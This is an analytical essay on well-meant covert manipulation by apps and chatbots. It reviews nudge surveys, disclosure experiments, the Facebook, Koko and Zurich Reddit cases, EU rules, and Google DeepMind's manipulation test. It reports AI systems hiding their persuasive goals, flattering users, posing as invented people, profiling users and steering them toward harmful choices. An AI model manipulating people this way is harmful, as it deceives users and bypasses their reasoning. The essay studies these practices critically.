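Someone who thinks that aims help determine what counts as manipulation could argue that people call a nudge more manipulative when they dislike its aim because the aim is part of what they mean by the word. But the participants were supposed to judge the method in general, and liberals and conservatives reacted to the same examples in opposite ways. If a bad aim makes a method more manipulative, at least one side must have misjudged which aims were bad.

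More charitably, Sunstein suggests that people may treat an example as information about how officials would use the method. A liberal who reads about tax breaks for the rich might expect officials to use it for similar policies and become wary. That would be a sensible reason to oppose giving officials the power to use the method, but not to think that telling people about their neighbours' behaviour had begun to affect them differently.

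The same could happen with the two apps. A Buddhist who reads that streaks can loosen attachment might rate them as less manipulative than a friend would after reading that they sell advertising, even though neither has learned how the fear of losing a streak affects a user at bedtime.

### Approving of a nudge and calling it manipulative

Sunstein and colleagues say that citizens object to manipulation but define it "quite narrowly". The clearest examples are subliminal advertising and road markings that create an illusion of speed, like those on Lake Shore Drive, which Americans rejected in Jung and Mellers's study. By contrast, 57% of Sunstein's American respondents approved of an obesity campaign that he had written to provoke disapproval. It showed children struggling as they exercised and adults calling obesity "a terrible curse".

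However, the surveys only measured approval. Three people might approve of the non-attachment system's alert about losing everything for different reasons. One might think the alert isn't manipulative because it may help the shopper, another might think it is manipulative but worth it, and the third might not have noticed that it is misleading. A high approval rate therefore wouldn't show how narrowly people define manipulation.

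Majorities in Australia, Brazil, China and South Africa approved of subliminal advertising to discourage smoking and overeating. Sunstein and colleagues suggest that people there may not find the idea troubling, or may think the goal is important enough to justify a method that would normally be unacceptable. If the second explanation is right, respondents could approve of the advertisements and still agree with critics that they are manipulative.

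A better test would show people the same alert in both apps and ask separately whether it is manipulative and whether it is acceptable. If people called both alerts equally manipulative but accepted only the alert meant to reduce craving, that would fit the argument that a good aim can outweigh the wrong but not remove the manipulation. If they called only the engagement system's alert manipulative, that would be some evidence that the everyday meaning of "manipulative" depends partly on the aim. That result wouldn't settle whether the shopper had less reason to object to the alert meant to reduce craving.

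The existing surveys also asked about cases rather different from AI influence on people's desires. The 15 policies in the international surveys all came from governments, and most concerned food, smoking, road safety or the environment, though some other research has included companies. In a survey of 952 people in Sweden and the United States, William Hagman and colleagues described a company that rearranged its cafeteria so employees would eat more healthily, and 82.6% of Swedes and 76.4% of Americans found this acceptable. But an employee who picks up an apple because it is at eye level can still love chocolate, so someone could approve of that cafeteria and object to an app that made its users stop enjoying chocolate.

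## What happens when people discover well-meant covert influence

The approval surveys asked people to judge influence that researchers had just described to them. But a shopper who learns that an app has been moving clothes down her feed for a year has already been influenced. She may be grateful, stop trusting the app or try to undo what it did.

### Reactance

Reactance is the urge to resist or reverse an influence that feels like a threat to one's freedom. The psychologist Jack Brehm developed the theory in the 1960s. *When Visual Communication Backfires* describes a causal chain in which a person believes she is free to choose, something threatens that freedom, she feels an urge to get it back, and she acts on that urge. The shopper might buy the coat the app was hiding. She might also restore her sense of freedom less directly, by deciding that the people behind the app are fools.

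According to *Threat to Freedom and the Detrimental Effect of Avoidance Goal Frames*, Brehm thought that researchers could only infer reactance from its effects. Many now use questionnaires instead. *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video*, a trial with 4,013 participants, measured threat by asking whether a message threatened their freedom to choose or tried to decide for them, pressure them or manipulate them. It measured reactance separately, by averaging answers about anger and negative thoughts. A participant could therefore call the message manipulative and still have a low reactance score.

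*Strategies and motives for resistance to persuasion* distinguishes threats to freedom from two other motives for resisting influence, reluctance to change and concern about deception. With covert re-ranking, the shopper could always search for the clothes the app had moved, so when she finds out, she may object less to losing options than to not being told.

### Telling people about a nudge in advance

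If reactance were strong, telling people about a nudge should weaken its effect. *Nudgeability* describes this as the reasoning behind the common claim that nudges work only "in the dark", which is similar to Luc Bovens's objection.

In experiments, telling people about defaults and other nudges mostly hasn't made the nudges less effective or less acceptable. *Defaults at Work*, a study of standing desks, summarises several experiments in which researchers revealed that a nudge was present, how it worked or what it was for. None of these disclosures significantly reduced the nudge's effect, and people felt just as autonomous and satisfied with their choices. *Transparent by choice* (Paunov, Vogel and colleagues, 2022) even found that people complied more with online defaults when the designer volunteered the information, possibly because doing so made the designer seem honest. In *Public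 acceptance of default nudges to promote healthy and sustainable food choices*, shoppers were considerably more accepting of a climate-friendly, pre-filled grocery cart when they knew about the default.

A study that reports "no significant reduction" may have missed a real one. If a default raises the share of people who choose salad from 40% to 60%, and disclosure lowers it to 55%, disclosure has removed a quarter of the effect, but an experiment with 100 people in each group would usually miss it. There is also little evidence from everyday settings. *Cueing healthier alternatives for take-away* found only one earlier field study of what happens when researchers disclose a healthy-eating nudge.

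Even so, the results count against the claim that benevolent influence must be covert to work. A default saves effort even when people know about it, and someone who already wants to eat better has no reason to reject it. Mira, who asked the non-attachment app to help her stop buying clothes at night, might well leave a disclosed filter on. Ruth, who loves her old cameras, would probably turn off a filter that hid them. If the developers kept her filter secret for that reason, they would be using secrecy to keep her from refusing it.

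### Telling people what a chatbot is trying to do

Disclosure has a larger effect when a chatbot is trying to change someone's mind. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies on behalf of a campaign. It had instructions to persuade with facts and to conceal that goal. Participants saw either no label, a prominent AI label, or that label with the chatbot's purpose and instructions.

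| What participants saw | Average shift towards the policy, on a 100-point scale |
|---|---|
| No label | 12.6 points |
| AI label | 13.1 points |
| AI label, purpose and instructions | 6.3 points |

The AI label made almost no difference, and a statistical test ruled out an effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. Nearly everyone already knew they were talking to software. Participants who knew the software's purpose shifted half as much, rated the conversation 0.62 points more manipulative on a seven-point scale, and argued back more. But they were not significantly angrier, so the experiment is clearer evidence of scrutiny than of full reactance.

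They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. They may have been reacting partly to the concealment, since the disclosure quoted the instruction telling the chatbot to hide its goal. An app that had never hidden its purpose might get a milder response.

About half the persuasion survived, perhaps because a good argument is still good when the listener knows why someone is making it. But to disclose how the non-attachment system's alert about losing everything works, the developers would have to tell the shopper that she is in no such danger, and she would then have little reason to be afraid.

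An influence that still works after people learn about it may not be acceptable, though. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 2,800 people discussed a personal dispute with a chatbot that treated whatever they had done as justified. Some saw a banner warning them that the chatbot was sycophantic, meaning too eager to agree. The warnings changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them. One possible reason, based on reactance theory, is that a chatbot that tells people they are right doesn't seem to threaten their freedom. An app that flattered its users could keep most of its influence over them after admitting to the flattery.

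### Facebook's emotional contagion experiment

In the experiments above, people learned about the influence before it had finished working, but Facebook users learned only in 2014 about a week-long experiment the company had run on 689,003 of them in 2012. Each time a user in the experiment loaded her feed, an emotional post of the type being studied had a 10% to 90% chance of not appearing, though she could still find it on her friend's page. Adam Kramer, Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who ran the study, reported tiny effects. People who saw fewer positive posts used roughly one fewer positive word per 1,000 in their own posts.

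The researchers described the experiment as one of the tests that Facebook runs to show people relevant and engaging content. They also argued that users had given informed consent by accepting the company's Data Use Policy. According to Discover magazine, many users were angry, as were privacy advocates. Bit by Bit's *Emotional Contagion* identifies two main complaints, that users had agreed to nothing beyond the standard terms of service and that nobody outside had properly reviewed the ethics. According to HIIG, a German internet research institute, the psychologist Tal Yarkoni replied that talk of manipulation was overblown, because the effects were small and platforms make similar nudges all the time. The fact that such nudges are common could equally be a reason to worry about them.

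The journal that published the study did not withdraw it. Its editor-in-chief, Verma, wrote in *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction* that the data collection may not have fully followed the principles of informed consent and the right to opt out. He added that Facebook, as a private company, had no obligation to follow the journal's usual rules. Cornell University, where two of the researchers had worked, confirmed that its ethics board had considered the study outside its remit because Facebook ran it for internal purposes.

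The two complaints apply equally to users whose posts became slightly more cheerful and users whose posts became gloomier. A person who didn't agree to let researchers alter her mood can object even if they improved it.

### Koko's AI-written messages of support

Koko is a non-profit service on which people ask for and offer emotional support. In January 2023 its co-founder, Rob Morris, announced on Twitter that Koko had supported about 4,000 people with help from OpenAI's language model GPT-3. The model drafted replies, and the people offering support could edit, send or reject them. New England Psychologist's *Koko Used GPT-3 AI Without Informed Consent from Users* quotes him as saying that, across about 30,000 messages, recipients rated the ones with AI help significantly higher and response times fell by half.

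Morris wrote that "once people learned the messages were co-created by a machine, it didn't work." Critics objected that Koko had experimented on people in distress without their informed consent or an independent review. Morris told Gizmodo that this was a misunderstanding. According to Gizmodo Australia, he explained that users had read about the bot when they joined, and that each message the bot helped write was labeled "written in collaboration with Koko Bot". Koko ended the test after a few days because, Morris said, it "felt kind of sterile".

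The case is often cited as evidence that people reject machine sympathy once they recognise it, but that evidence is anecdotal and Morris's accounts are hard to reconcile. If every message carried the notice, people gave the high ratings despite being told. *Stephen* (Lethbridge, 2023), a short radio station report, adds that by Morris's later account, the people who "learned" were himself and his team. In that case, his remark describes how Koko's staff came to feel about the project, not how recipients reacted to discovering a secret.

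### The University of Zurich's accounts on Reddit

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich joined these arguments through AI-run accounts without telling anyone. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) counts 34 accounts and analyses 1,532 of their comments on 1,515 discussions. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments in total. For each discussion, the software wrote 16 possible replies and posted the one a language model ranked highest. Some replies also drew on the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from old posts.

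The accounts used invented identities. The moderators' announcement, reproduced in AI Incident Database's *META* (2025), lists one that posed as a rape victim, another as a trauma counsellor, and a third as a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers acknowledged breaking the forum's rules and apologised. They said that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the rules. They also said their findings would help people defend themselves against manipulation by AI.

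The moderators replied that they would have refused permission and that people didn't visit the forum "to be experimented upon". They added that OpenAI had studied the same question using a downloaded copy of the forum's data. They complained to the university and asked it to apologise and advise against publication. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". According to 404 Media, Reddit banned the accounts and prepared formal legal demands.

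The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter review, including coordination with online communities before future studies. It initially defended publication, saying that the project "yields important insights" and that its risks were minimal. The researchers later decided not to publish, "of their own accord", the university told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*).

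Most of these reactions came from moderators and Reddit's management, so they don't show how a typical recipient of the comments felt. The accounts also hid that they were software, lied about their experiences and profiled people, so it is unclear which of these caused the most offence. A study without the false identities might have provoked a much milder response.

It is also doubtful that secrecy was necessary. Vuk, Sarasua and Gilardi (2025), in *LLM-Based Bot Broadens the Range of Arguments in Online Discussions*, found that the bot had this effect even when users knew it was AI. Broadening a discussion openly is easier than changing someone's mind openly, but Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot was also no less persuasive when it carried a label. But their participants talked with it one-to-one and already knew it was software, while people on a forum often don't know they are talking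 to a bot.

### Trust after people find out

That difference in expectations helps explain why research on AI labels seems contradictory. Oliver Schilke and Martin Reimann ran 13 experiments with more than 3,000 participants and found that people trusted individuals and organisations less after learning that they had used AI. According to *LLM or Human?* (2026), participants saw the use of AI as less legitimate, and those with positive views of AI lost less trust. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) adds that the penalty for AI-written content appears where people believe some of the content comes from AI and some from humans. Someone who thought a stranger had taken the time to comfort her has more to lose from discovering it was AI than a user of a meditation chatbot, who already knows what she is talking to.

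*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* compares people who found out about a hidden aim during a conversation with people who found out afterwards. In the study, 488 Americans asked a chatbot for advice while it secretly steered them towards something harmful, such as risky investments. After the chatbot's third reply, about half began getting warnings that named its tactics and aims. The warned group's beliefs moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's position on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the others.

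At the end, the researchers told everyone the chatbot's real aim. People who had received no warnings then thought less of its advice, and on three of five measures their opinion fell more sharply than that of people who had been warned. They still thought better of the advice than the warned group did, so finding out late didn't fully undo the good impression the chatbot had made.

Both groups also ended the study with less trust in AI assistants in general. A misleading meditation app could likewise make people warier of honest ones. But every hidden aim in this study was harmful, so the results can't show whether people would have forgiven a well-meant one.

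### Whether a good motive softens the reaction

Some evidence suggests that people react more strongly against influence when the motive is selfish. *The Dynamic Reactance Interaction* asked people to imagine a disagreement between a doctor and a patient over treatment. People in the patient's role reported more reactance when the doctor had something to gain from the outcome. The difference was fairly large, but the patients who reacted most strongly had also had a treatment imposed on them. They may have been reacting to the pressure as well as the motive.

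Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's results give less support to the idea that people forgive influence in a good cause. Participants who already favoured a policy were less angry and argued back less overall, but the effect of learning the chatbot's purpose did not detectably differ between them and the policy's opponents. This contrasts with the survey finding that people judge a nudge more kindly when it serves a goal they share. Still, people can agree with a campaign without believing it is meant to help them, and the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest difference.

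The three public cases can't show whether a good aim softens people's reactions. Facebook said it wanted to improve feeds, Koko to improve support and the Zurich team to protect people against manipulation, and all three met with anger. People might have been angrier if the same organisations had done the same things purely for money, but nobody can observe that. Reporters are also more likely to cover cases that provoke outrage than cases where users learn about a hidden nudge and don't mind.

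A direct test would use the same covert technique in two versions of an app and tell users about it after eight weeks. Half would learn that the developers wanted to reduce users' craving, and half that they wanted to sell more advertising. Researchers could then measure anger, trust and whether people kept the app. Users would also need a way to verify the motive, because people who have just learned they were deceived have good reason to doubt the explanation they are given.

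### Lost trust as a cost and as evidence of a wrong

The harm from lost trust is partly practical, and developers can estimate that part. In the earlier example, an honest explanation saves the average shopper $4 a week and the misleading alert saves her $5. Suppose everyone who discovers that the alert was misleading deletes the app and returns to her old spending. If a fraction d of users find out, the alert saves an average of 5 × (1 − d) dollars a week. Once more than 20% find out, it saves less than the honest explanation.

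The cost of discovery can't be the only thing wrong with the alert, because the developers could reduce that cost by hiding the truth better. If only 1% of users found out, the average saving would be $4.95, and the alert would again save more than the alternative. But better concealment wouldn't make the alert any fairer to the other 99%.

People can also lose trust when nobody has wronged them. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* mentions a study in which 565 participants rated identical paintings lower when they were labeled as made by AI. An app that truthfully labels its breathing exercises as written by a language model may lose users' trust in a similar way. Conversely, people can be wronged without suspecting it. Before the final disclosure in the DISARM study, participants who had received no warnings rated the chatbot's good intentions 5.02 out of 7 on average.

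The reason for the shopper's distrust matters. If she stops trusting the developers because they frightened her with a risk they knew she didn't face, she is responding to how they treated her. If she finds machine-written kindness eerie, her discomfort is real but isn't evidence that they did anything wrong. We can't tell which reason applies from how angry she is, since Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's participants recognised manipulation without becoming noticeably angrier. It would be more useful to ask whether she would still object if the alert had helped her exactly as the developers hoped.

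## How laws and developers' rules treat well-meant manipulation

The European Union's main ban on manipulation by AI, Article 5 of the EU AI Act, covers a manipulative technique only if it distorts people's behaviour and causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to. A shopper who would object to the alert even if it had helped her therefore couldn't rely on this ban. Other rules and proposals focus on the technique itself, or on how compulsively people use a product, so how much a good aim can help a developer depends on the rule.

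### The AI Act's ban

The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank. The European Commission's *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which aren't binding, divide it into four conditions. All four must hold:

- Someone puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal techniques, which work outside people's awareness, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
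- The technique has "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting behaviour. This means that it appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision and leads them to one they wouldn't otherwise have made.
- The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban is therefore defined by a means and two effects. Companies that break it risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

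Because an effect is enough to trigger the ban, developers can't defend themselves by saying they didn't mean to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* also points out. The Commission gives the example of a well-being chatbot built to keep people healthy. If the chatbot exploits some users' vulnerabilities and gets them to exercise without rest or water, and one of them could foreseeably have a heart attack, the ban applies whatever the provider intended.

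The ban can also apply when no human chose the technique. The Commission mentions systems that learn to manipulate from their training data or because manipulation earns them better ratings from people. Both example apps could learn to do so in a similar way. But the Commission wouldn't treat the technique as purposefully manipulative if the manipulation is incidental and the provider has taken suitable precautions.

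### How the harm requirement treats the two apps

Suppose both apps send the alert about losing everything to people who are in no such danger. The Commission cites an EU Court of Justice ruling that accurate information can mislead people if its presentation distorts their decisions, so the alert could count as deceptive in either app. One alert might influence people too little to meet the third condition, but a year of alerts might meet it.

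The apps differ most on harm. The Commission lists physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and judges its significance by its severity, scale, duration and reversibility, and by how vulnerable the people affected are. It says addictive design can cause anxiety, depression and insomnia. An engagement system that keeps an anxious woman scrolling until four every morning could meet the condition of significant harm, while a non-attachment system that frightens her for an evening and saves her $60 a month probably wouldn't.

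But the harm requirement can also exempt a system built to increase engagement from the ban. The Commission describes a companion chatbot whose human-like manner makes users more engaged. It falls outside the ban as long as it doesn't manipulate people in ways likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy dependency. Getting someone to watch ten extra minutes of video wouldn't be significant harm, even if the platform acted cynically.

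Three of the Commission's examples resemble the non-attachment system, and each escapes the ban for a different reason:

| System that uses subliminal techniques | Why the ban doesn't apply | Does the reason depend on consent? |
|---|---|---|
| A language-learning app | It is open about its methods and users freely choose it, so it isn't manipulative | Yes |
| Psychological treatment or physical rehabilitation | It is lawful medical treatment that meets medical standards | Yes, explicit consent from the patient or a legal representative |
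| A therapeutic chatbot that steers people to quit smoking | It isn't likely to cause significant harm | The example doesn't mention consent |

The medical exception comes from recital 29, part of the Act's introductory text. It wouldn't protect a meditation app that secretly tried to get people to stop shopping, because the app isn't medical treatment and nobody has consented to any. The app might still escape the ban for the same reason as the quit-smoking chatbot. The Commission accepts that the chatbot's users may feel some discomfort and stress, but considers these temporary and "outweighed by the long-term benefits for users' health".

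Under that reasoning, a good aim can help a developer indirectly, since a system designed to benefit people is less likely to harm them. The reasoning doesn't show that the method is acceptable. The Commission lists the chatbot among manipulative, deceptive and exploitative systems that are unlikely to cause significant harm, and adds that other EU laws still apply.

The reasoning also depends on agreement about what counts as a benefit. Few people dispute that quitting smoking is good for a smoker's health, but it isn't clear that Ruth benefits from losing her love of old cameras. Still, she might have trouble showing that she suffered any of the four kinds of harm. If the app weakened her interest gradually, she might feel no distress, and she would save money. The change could be permanent, but that would only make an existing harm more significant.

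The non-attachment system could still fall under the ban if it harmed a small minority, such as the few users who might panic at the alert. In the Commission's well-being example, the ban applies if certain users come to serious harm and the provider hasn't taken suitable precautions. When a system personalises its influence, authorities may also examine its effect on particular people instead of on an average user.

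A companion ban, Article 5(1)(b), covers AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It requires significant harm but not an impaired ability to make an informed decision. Severe debt can count as such a situation, but loneliness can't, because anyone may be lonely. Of the two bans, only the first could therefore apply to an app that frightened lonely people into meditating.

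### Addictive design and the Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026, the European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act, which would replace the EU's main directive on unfair commercial practices. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that Article 10 would ban online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate consumers" or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. A similar ban in the Digital Services Act covers only online platforms, but Article 10 would cover every trader with an online interface, including a company that sells a meditation app.

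The proposed ban is closer to a rule about means. According to the Commission's AI guidelines, EU consumer law has no threshold of significant harm, so the developers of the non-attachment system couldn't defend themselves by showing that the alert did little damage. They might still argue that the word "otherwise" implies that manipulation matters only when it distorts an economic decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* that the proposal treats continuing to use a service as a "transactional decision", which would make that defence harder. An alert that kept a subscriber using the app could therefore count as distorting an economic decision.

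The proposal's separate rules on addictive design would let users switch off features that encourage excessive or compulsive use. The Society for Computers & Law's *Digital Fairness Act* lists persistent notifications and autoplay among the Commission's concerns. Breaking these rules would be unfair in itself, and the National Law Review's *The Digital Fairness Act* says an authority wouldn't have to show that the feature was likely to distort anyone's decision. The National Law Review article also names fitness apps among the products that use features the new chapter regulates.

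A meditation app could face the same duty as a video platform if its notifications or streaks encouraged compulsive use. That would help people who become fixated on their streaks. But a rule about excessive use wouldn't protect Ruth from an app that took ten minutes a day and gradually changed what she cared about.

Some critics say the proposal goes too far, and others say it doesn't go far enough. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, argues that the Commission has no clinical evidence that these features cause addiction, and that defining them by "compulsive" or "excessive" use could class books and television as addictive too. Meditation presents the same difficulty, because the time spent doesn't show whether someone who practises for two hours a day is devoted or unable to stop.

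Other critics object that users would have to find the switch. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, argues that the proposal leaves too much of the work to users. The Belgian MEP Kathleen Van Brempt, in The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams*, complains about "hiding an 'off' switch in the settings" when the apps are designed to undermine people's choices. Her political group wants addictive features to stay off until a user explicitly agrees to them. That would suit the paired example better than an off switch, because Mira could turn on the notifications she wants and a woman who came for sleep music would never receive them.

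Parliament and the member states' governments still have to agree on a text before any of this becomes law, and the rules would apply 12 months after the act entered into force. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, observe that this proposal and the KIDS Act, a recent proposal to protect children online, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions. Meanwhile, the Commission is using the Digital Services Act. In July 2026 it preliminarily found that infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations on Facebook and Instagram may break that law, according to Fakti.bg's *EU proposes measures to tackle dependence on social media*.

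### A right not to be manipulated

In his 2025 book *Manipulation*, Cass Sunstein proposes a legal right against manipulation. Such a right would be based on how someone treated a person, so in principle a shopper could invoke it against either app without proving significant harm.

An absolute right not to be manipulated would forbid even the doctor in Sunstein's example from manipulating a patient for the sake of her health. A right with an exception for every benevolent manipulator would let the designer of the non-attachment system decide when the exception applied. Lawmakers could instead limit the exception to emergencies, such as the case of the man about to drive home drunk.

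Consent could also matter. If Mira had agreed to guilt-inducing reminders after seeing examples, she would have waived part of her right, but her agreement to the app's general terms wouldn't show that she had. The opt-in well-being mode for chatbots would make such consent easier to prove, if people knew which methods they were choosing.

### Google's test for harmful manipulation

Companies' rules for their own models can cover conduct that the law allows. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind report that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to refer to harmful manipulation or related ideas in public documents such as model cards and behaviour specifications. A company needs a way to detect manipulation to check whether its model follows such a rule. The Google researchers published one in March 2026 and tested it on Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

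They define manipulation as influencing someone's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening her capacity to reason, for example by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information. They count the process itself as a harm, so they use "manipulation" and "harmful manipulation" interchangeably. The quit-smoking chatbot that escapes the AI Act's ban could therefore still count as harmful under their definition.

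The participants lived in the UK, the US and India. Each rated a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between two invented investment funds, or chose between two invented food supplements. The researchers then assigned them to one of three groups:

- Some talked with a model that had a hidden goal and instructions to use particular manipulative tactics.
- Others talked with a model that had a hidden goal but instructions not to deceive them or invent misinformation.
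- The rest read information cards that favoured one side.

Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition, asking to see an adviser or giving up part of a bonus. Another language model checked the replies in the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises and false urgency. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate, and in 8.8% of replies from the model that had a hidden goal but was not told to manipulate.

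The instructions to manipulate usually made little difference. In the policy study, both models changed opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between the two models. However, when the model was told to manipulate, more people became firmer in their existing views about the funds, and more people reversed their views about the supplements. Overall, the model had the most influence in finance and the least in health, where the cards were unusually persuasive. Results in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures.

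Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less change in opinion, while disparaging other groups was associated with more. This is only a weak reason to doubt that the non-attachment system needs frightening alerts. The model may have used guilt and fear when people were already resisting, and that resistance would explain the smaller change.

### What the test leaves unmeasured

A company could instead use the AI Act's definition of manipulation and count only cases likely to cause significant harm. Suppose a quit-smoking chatbot made people feel guilty in 300 of 1,000 conversations and nobody suffered significant harm. The company would count no cases under that definition, whereas counting manipulative tactics would give a rate of 30%. Some philosophical definitions of manipulation also include harm to the target, so a test based on them could miss the same conduct.

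Google's test avoids this problem but has other gaps. Its eight tactics don't include flattery, streaks or the careful selection of true but frightening stories. It measures opinions and immediate choices, not what people want months later, and Akbulut and colleagues note that they didn't study mental health or companionship. They also didn't compare a goal that participants would welcome with one they would reject, so the results can't show whether a model puts more pressure on people when it has a good cause.

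That possibility should be tested, because the chatbot that Williams and colleagues trained to win approval often justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's well-being. Researchers could give one model three goals in turn: to sell someone more clothes, to help her buy fewer because she has asked, and to make her want fewer when she hasn't asked. They would let the model choose its methods and count how often it used each tactic under each goal. They could then ask participants, right after the conversation and again months later, what they wanted and whether they accepted how the model had influenced them. If the model used guilt as often for the second and third goals as for the first, a rule that banned only harmful outcomes would still allow much of that pressure.
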